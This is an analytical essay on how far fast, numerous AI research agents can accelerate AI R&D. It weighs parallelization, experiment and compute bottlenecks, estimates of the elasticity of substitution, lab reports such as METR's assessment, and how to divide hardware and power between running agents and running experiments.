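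If a project can use at most 20,000 agents at once, the millions more that the GPUs could run add nothing to it, whereas in the formula s × N^λ every extra copy adds something. The 25,000 fast agents on wafers could fill all 20,000 places, and the project would get the full benefit of their speed whatever λ is.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The best-known case of research by a very large group of agents supports using many agents. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

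Together, the agents worked for up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. OpenAI fit that into less than four days, so the problem must have divided fairly well among them. Mathematics is unusually suitable for this because agents can try many approaches at once, and once a computer has checked an intermediate result, every other agent can build on it without checking it again.

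The 88 hours also limit the length of any chain of dependent steps. At 50 tokens per second, a single agent can write about 16 million tokens in 88 hours, so if the agents ran at roughly that speed, no line of reasoning in the project was longer than 16 million tokens. At 750 tokens per second, an agent could write that many in about six hours.

If the model was about the size assumed for GPT-5.6 Sol or somewhat smaller, 10,000 copies at 50 tokens per second would fit on 13 to 21 racks of GPUs, which draw 2 to 3 megawatts. The same power would run only 64 to 100 fast agents on wafers. With a 14-fold speedup, those agents would need 63 to 79 hours to do the same amount of research labour if λ is 0.5, and 158 to 215 hours if λ is 0.7. OpenAI would need about 300 megawatts of wafers to run all 10,000 agents at the higher speed.

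We can't determine the right value of λ from this case, because nobody has reported how far a hundred or a thousand agents would have got in the same time. A dispute over credit also makes the case harder to interpret. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from outside, the agents mainly had to carry it out, which is easier to divide among many agents than finding it. If they found the idea themselves, large groups are good at more of the research process than Trammell's Einstein example suggests.

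Buckmaster and Alpöge later made heavy use of AI to solve a version of the problem with no outside force. They released their proof on November 20, and Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026) describes it. The two mathematicians went further than the 10,000 agents had, but they took much longer than 88 hours and could build on existing work.

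## Experiments and computing power as limits on fast researchers

A mathematical proof needs little besides reasoning and a computer to check it. Most AI research also needs experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make a GPU train a model any sooner. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours planning and coding an experiment, which then runs for ten hours. Planning and coding ten times as fast cuts each round from 20 hours to 11, so by Amdahl's law the work goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

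Researchers also share a limited amount of computing power. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPUs for experiments, and each experiment uses 100 GPUs for ten hours. The GPUs can run 240 experiments a day. If the researchers already prepare 240 a day and become ten times as fast, they can prepare 2,400 a day, but 2,160 of those have to wait.

### Long runs and full GPUs

A laboratory can shorten an experiment by spreading it over more GPUs. On 1,000 GPUs, the ten-hour experiment might take one hour. The laboratory could then run only ten experiments at once, so it would still complete at most 240 a day.

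This suits a small group of fast researchers. If 100 researchers share the 10,000 GPUs equally, each gets a result after ten hours. If 10,000 researchers share them, each has one GPU, and the same experiment takes 1,000 hours. Both groups run the same number of experiments in the same time, but ten experiments that each build on the last take about four days of running time in the small group and more than a year in the large one. The large group could take turns on bigger shares, but then most of its members would be waiting at any moment.

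Some runs are long even on a whole data centre. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a frontier model can take three months or more. If each model had to help develop the next, a laboratory could train at most about four generations a year, however fast its researchers were. It could instead keep improving one model with further training, or find more efficient methods that reach the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear how far these workarounds can go, and that there is no direct evidence of how much long runs slow progress.

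### How a shortage of compute caps the gain

Economists describe the effect of limited computing power with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input. The version in this debate is:

progress = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ (rho) depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

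elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. If it is 1 or more, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

If researchers become ten times as fast, L rises to 10 while C stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.71, ρ is −0.4 and L^ρ is 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and raising that to the power of −2.5 gives 2.4, so research goes 2.4 times as fast. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero and progress levels off at 5.7 times today's rate.

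| Elasticity | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

For a tenfold speedup, an elasticity from 0.71 to 1 gives a gain of about 2.4 to 3.2 times. The exact elasticity matters much more to a laboratory that raises its research labour a hundredfold or more.

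A low elasticity also changes what a laboratory should buy next. If it already has ten times the labour and the elasticity is 0.71, doubling labour again makes research 20 percent faster, while doubling the computing power for experiments makes it 61 percent faster. Even these gains assume that researchers who work ten times faster supply ten times the labour, which is too optimistic if they spend half of each round waiting for an experiment to finish.

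### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily compute can replace labour, the more strongly companies should have shifted towards it:

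ln(research compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that faster researchers can get around a shortage of compute.

The other version of the estimate assumes that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful, and measures compute by the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing without more compute.

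The results differ because a single calculation became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they were replacing labour with it if its price was falling, or that they could not do without it if its price was rising.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the employee counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final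 training runs, though the definitions may differ. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting it wrong would not matter, but if it changed over the years, both elasticities could be wrong.

The high estimate is also sensitive to how one calculates the price of compute. In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, a different calculation lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the elasticity directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

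### Whether better thinking can replace experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes an argument by writers at Epoch AI, who acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in AI research. They instead used a value of 0.7 from American manufacturing, and concluded that an equally low value in AI research would stop AI from accelerating its own software progress before efficiency had risen even tenfold.

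Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought article, doubts that estimates from manufacturing are a good guide. In most of the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or smarter ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

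AI researchers have options that a washing-machine factory lacks, such as running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Davidson points out that over the past ten years training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

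Small tests can mislead, however. Chan and colleagues mention that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only small gains in small runs. A laboratory that tested it only on tiny models might have dropped it.

Researchers can also choose their experiments more carefully. Suppose one idea in ten works, and the 240 daily experiments produce 24 successes. If faster researchers use their extra time to compare ideas and raise the success rate to one in five, the same GPUs produce 48. Perfect judgement would produce 240, a tenfold gain and the most possible from the same number of experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems can already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work.

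Stopping bad runs early also saves compute. If a fast agent watched every run and could recognise failures after the first of their ten hours, the average experiment would take 1.9 hours, and the GPUs could run more than five times as many experiments.

Davidson considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible and thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. The argument about better and smaller experiments is convincing for a speedup of about tenfold, because laboratories have probably not exhausted these savings, but it is much weaker for a thousandfold speedup. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

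### What happens inside the laboratories

OpenAI gives the most direct account of fast streams changing experimental work. Its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning. When OpenAI announced Ultrafast in August, it said it saw this loop shortening so that several rounds fit into a working day.

OpenAI gave no measurements and did not say what the experiments were. Faster text generation does not speed up training on GPUs, so the batches probably consisted largely of models writing text or agents carrying out tasks. The claim is plausible for that kind of experiment. If a 12-hour batch ran 5.6 times as fast, as the tasks in Cerebras' GDPval test did, it would take just over two hours, and four batches would fit into a nine-hour day.

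OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring runs had grown considerably, while high-level planning was still a tiny share. The figures count tokens rather than hours, so they do not measure how long researchers wait for results.

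Agents also wait for people. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes its part in half an hour may then wait longer than that for a reply.

The most thorough outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, according to *AI R&D Is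 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot check these findings well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The absence of a bottleneck does not show that labour can replace compute, because Anthropic may simply have added compute as its researchers sped up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this argument with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

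progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This production function has an elasticity of 1. Ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both labour and compute makes it ten times as fast. If the company increased compute in step with labour, labour would account for 55 percent of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the 44 percent figure is a plausible correction rather than a measurement.

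### Which research gains most from speed

The table shows, for different kinds of work, how much a researcher gains from thinking ten times as fast. It assumes each round takes ten hours of thinking and writing at ordinary speed, followed by a wait. The waits are illustrative.

| Work | Wait in each round | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with computer-checked proofs | 6 minutes | 9.2 |
| Debugging | 30 minutes | 7.0 |
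| Short experiments on small models | 2 hours | 4.0 |
| Overnight training runs | 12 hours | 1.7 |
| Training a frontier model | 3 months | 1.0 |

Mathematics gains the most because a computer can check a proof quickly and without using the GPUs that experiments need.

Debugging is similar when a programmer can reproduce the fault quickly. OpenAI reports that its agents are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Several of its teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Speed matters even more during an outage, when engineers have to read logs and test explanations while the system is still failing. But if a fault appears only after three days of training, even a fast agent has to wait three days to see whether its fix worked.

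Short experiments gain less, and only if GPUs are available. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making existing models run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Easy gains can also run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical performance, no improvement can more than double its speed. If training consists of two parts that use equal compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient.

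Research that depends on the physical world may gain the least. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where feedback can be slower, noisier and more expensive than in AI research.

### Competition for wafers and power

Chips for fast researchers could take resources away from the chips that run their experiments. The two kinds compete little for manufacturing capacity, since LPUs and wafer-scale chips need neither HBM nor TSMC's newest process. They compete more for power, because the same supply can run either kind. OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of wafer-scale chips. That much power could instead run about 375,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which could train models and test ideas as well as run agents.

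Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how to divide the power. Suppose AI does all the research and labour grows with the number of copies to the power λ, as it does with a parallelization penalty. The best share of power for running the researchers is then:

share = 0.55 × λ ÷ (0.55 × λ + 0.45)

The researchers' share of the power comes to 38 percent if λ is 0.5 and 46 percent if λ is 0.7, with the rest going to experiments. The share is the same for GPUs and wafers, because a better chip multiplies research labour by the same factor whatever the amount of power. If the elasticity is below 1, a laboratory that gets better chips for its researchers should move some of their power to experiments.

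A laboratory can quickly reassign GPUs to other work. In August, new security restrictions at OpenAI cut the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Wafer-scale chips would be harder to reassign to training experiments.

### Fast chips for training

Reinforcement learning already depends partly on per-stream speed. The model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts its weights according to which attempts succeed. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second and just over 2 minutes at 750. A thousand rounds of such attempts, run one after another, would take 23 days at the lower speed and a day and a half at the higher one, not counting the time spent running tools and adjusting the weights.

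The wafers would need new weights after every round, but refilling a wafer's memory takes only about 0.3 seconds. On GPUs, a laboratory can avoid much of the delay by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish, though some attempts then use slightly outdated weights.

The rest of training runs well on large numbers of GPUs, because each step processes a huge batch of text in parallel. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern considers how this might change. A better training method might need billions of small steps, each depending on the one before. For example, the software might create the most useful next piece of training data, train on it immediately and then discard it. A model's design might also require it to read its training text in order. Adding GPUs would slow such a run down, because of the time spent communicating with them.

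The best hardware would then be a single processor that completes one training step as fast as possible. Gwern considers Cerebras the obvious candidate and rules out Groq's chips because they don't do training. Suppose a wafer takes 1 millisecond per step and a GPU takes 50. A run that lasts half a year on the wafer would take 25 years on the GPU, so competitors without such hardware could not catch up.

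The factor of 50 is an assumption. Gwern cites a Cerebras example of a wafer solving a system of equations about 70 times as fast as a cluster of ordinary processors, but both the calculation and the competing hardware were different. If the advantage were only threefold, as it may be over GPUs tuned for a single stream of a large model, the GPU run would take a year and a half, a serious but not hopeless delay.

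Memory would also be a problem, because training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights along with their adjustments and running averages. A trillion-parameter model would fill more than 360 wafers to train, compared with 12 to run with 4-bit weights.

Gwern puts the chance of such a shift below 25 percent, but thinks a company spending $100 billion on GPUs should spend more than $100 million to insure against it. One way would be to buy options on future Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's option on extra Cerebras capacity is similar, although that contract is for inference.
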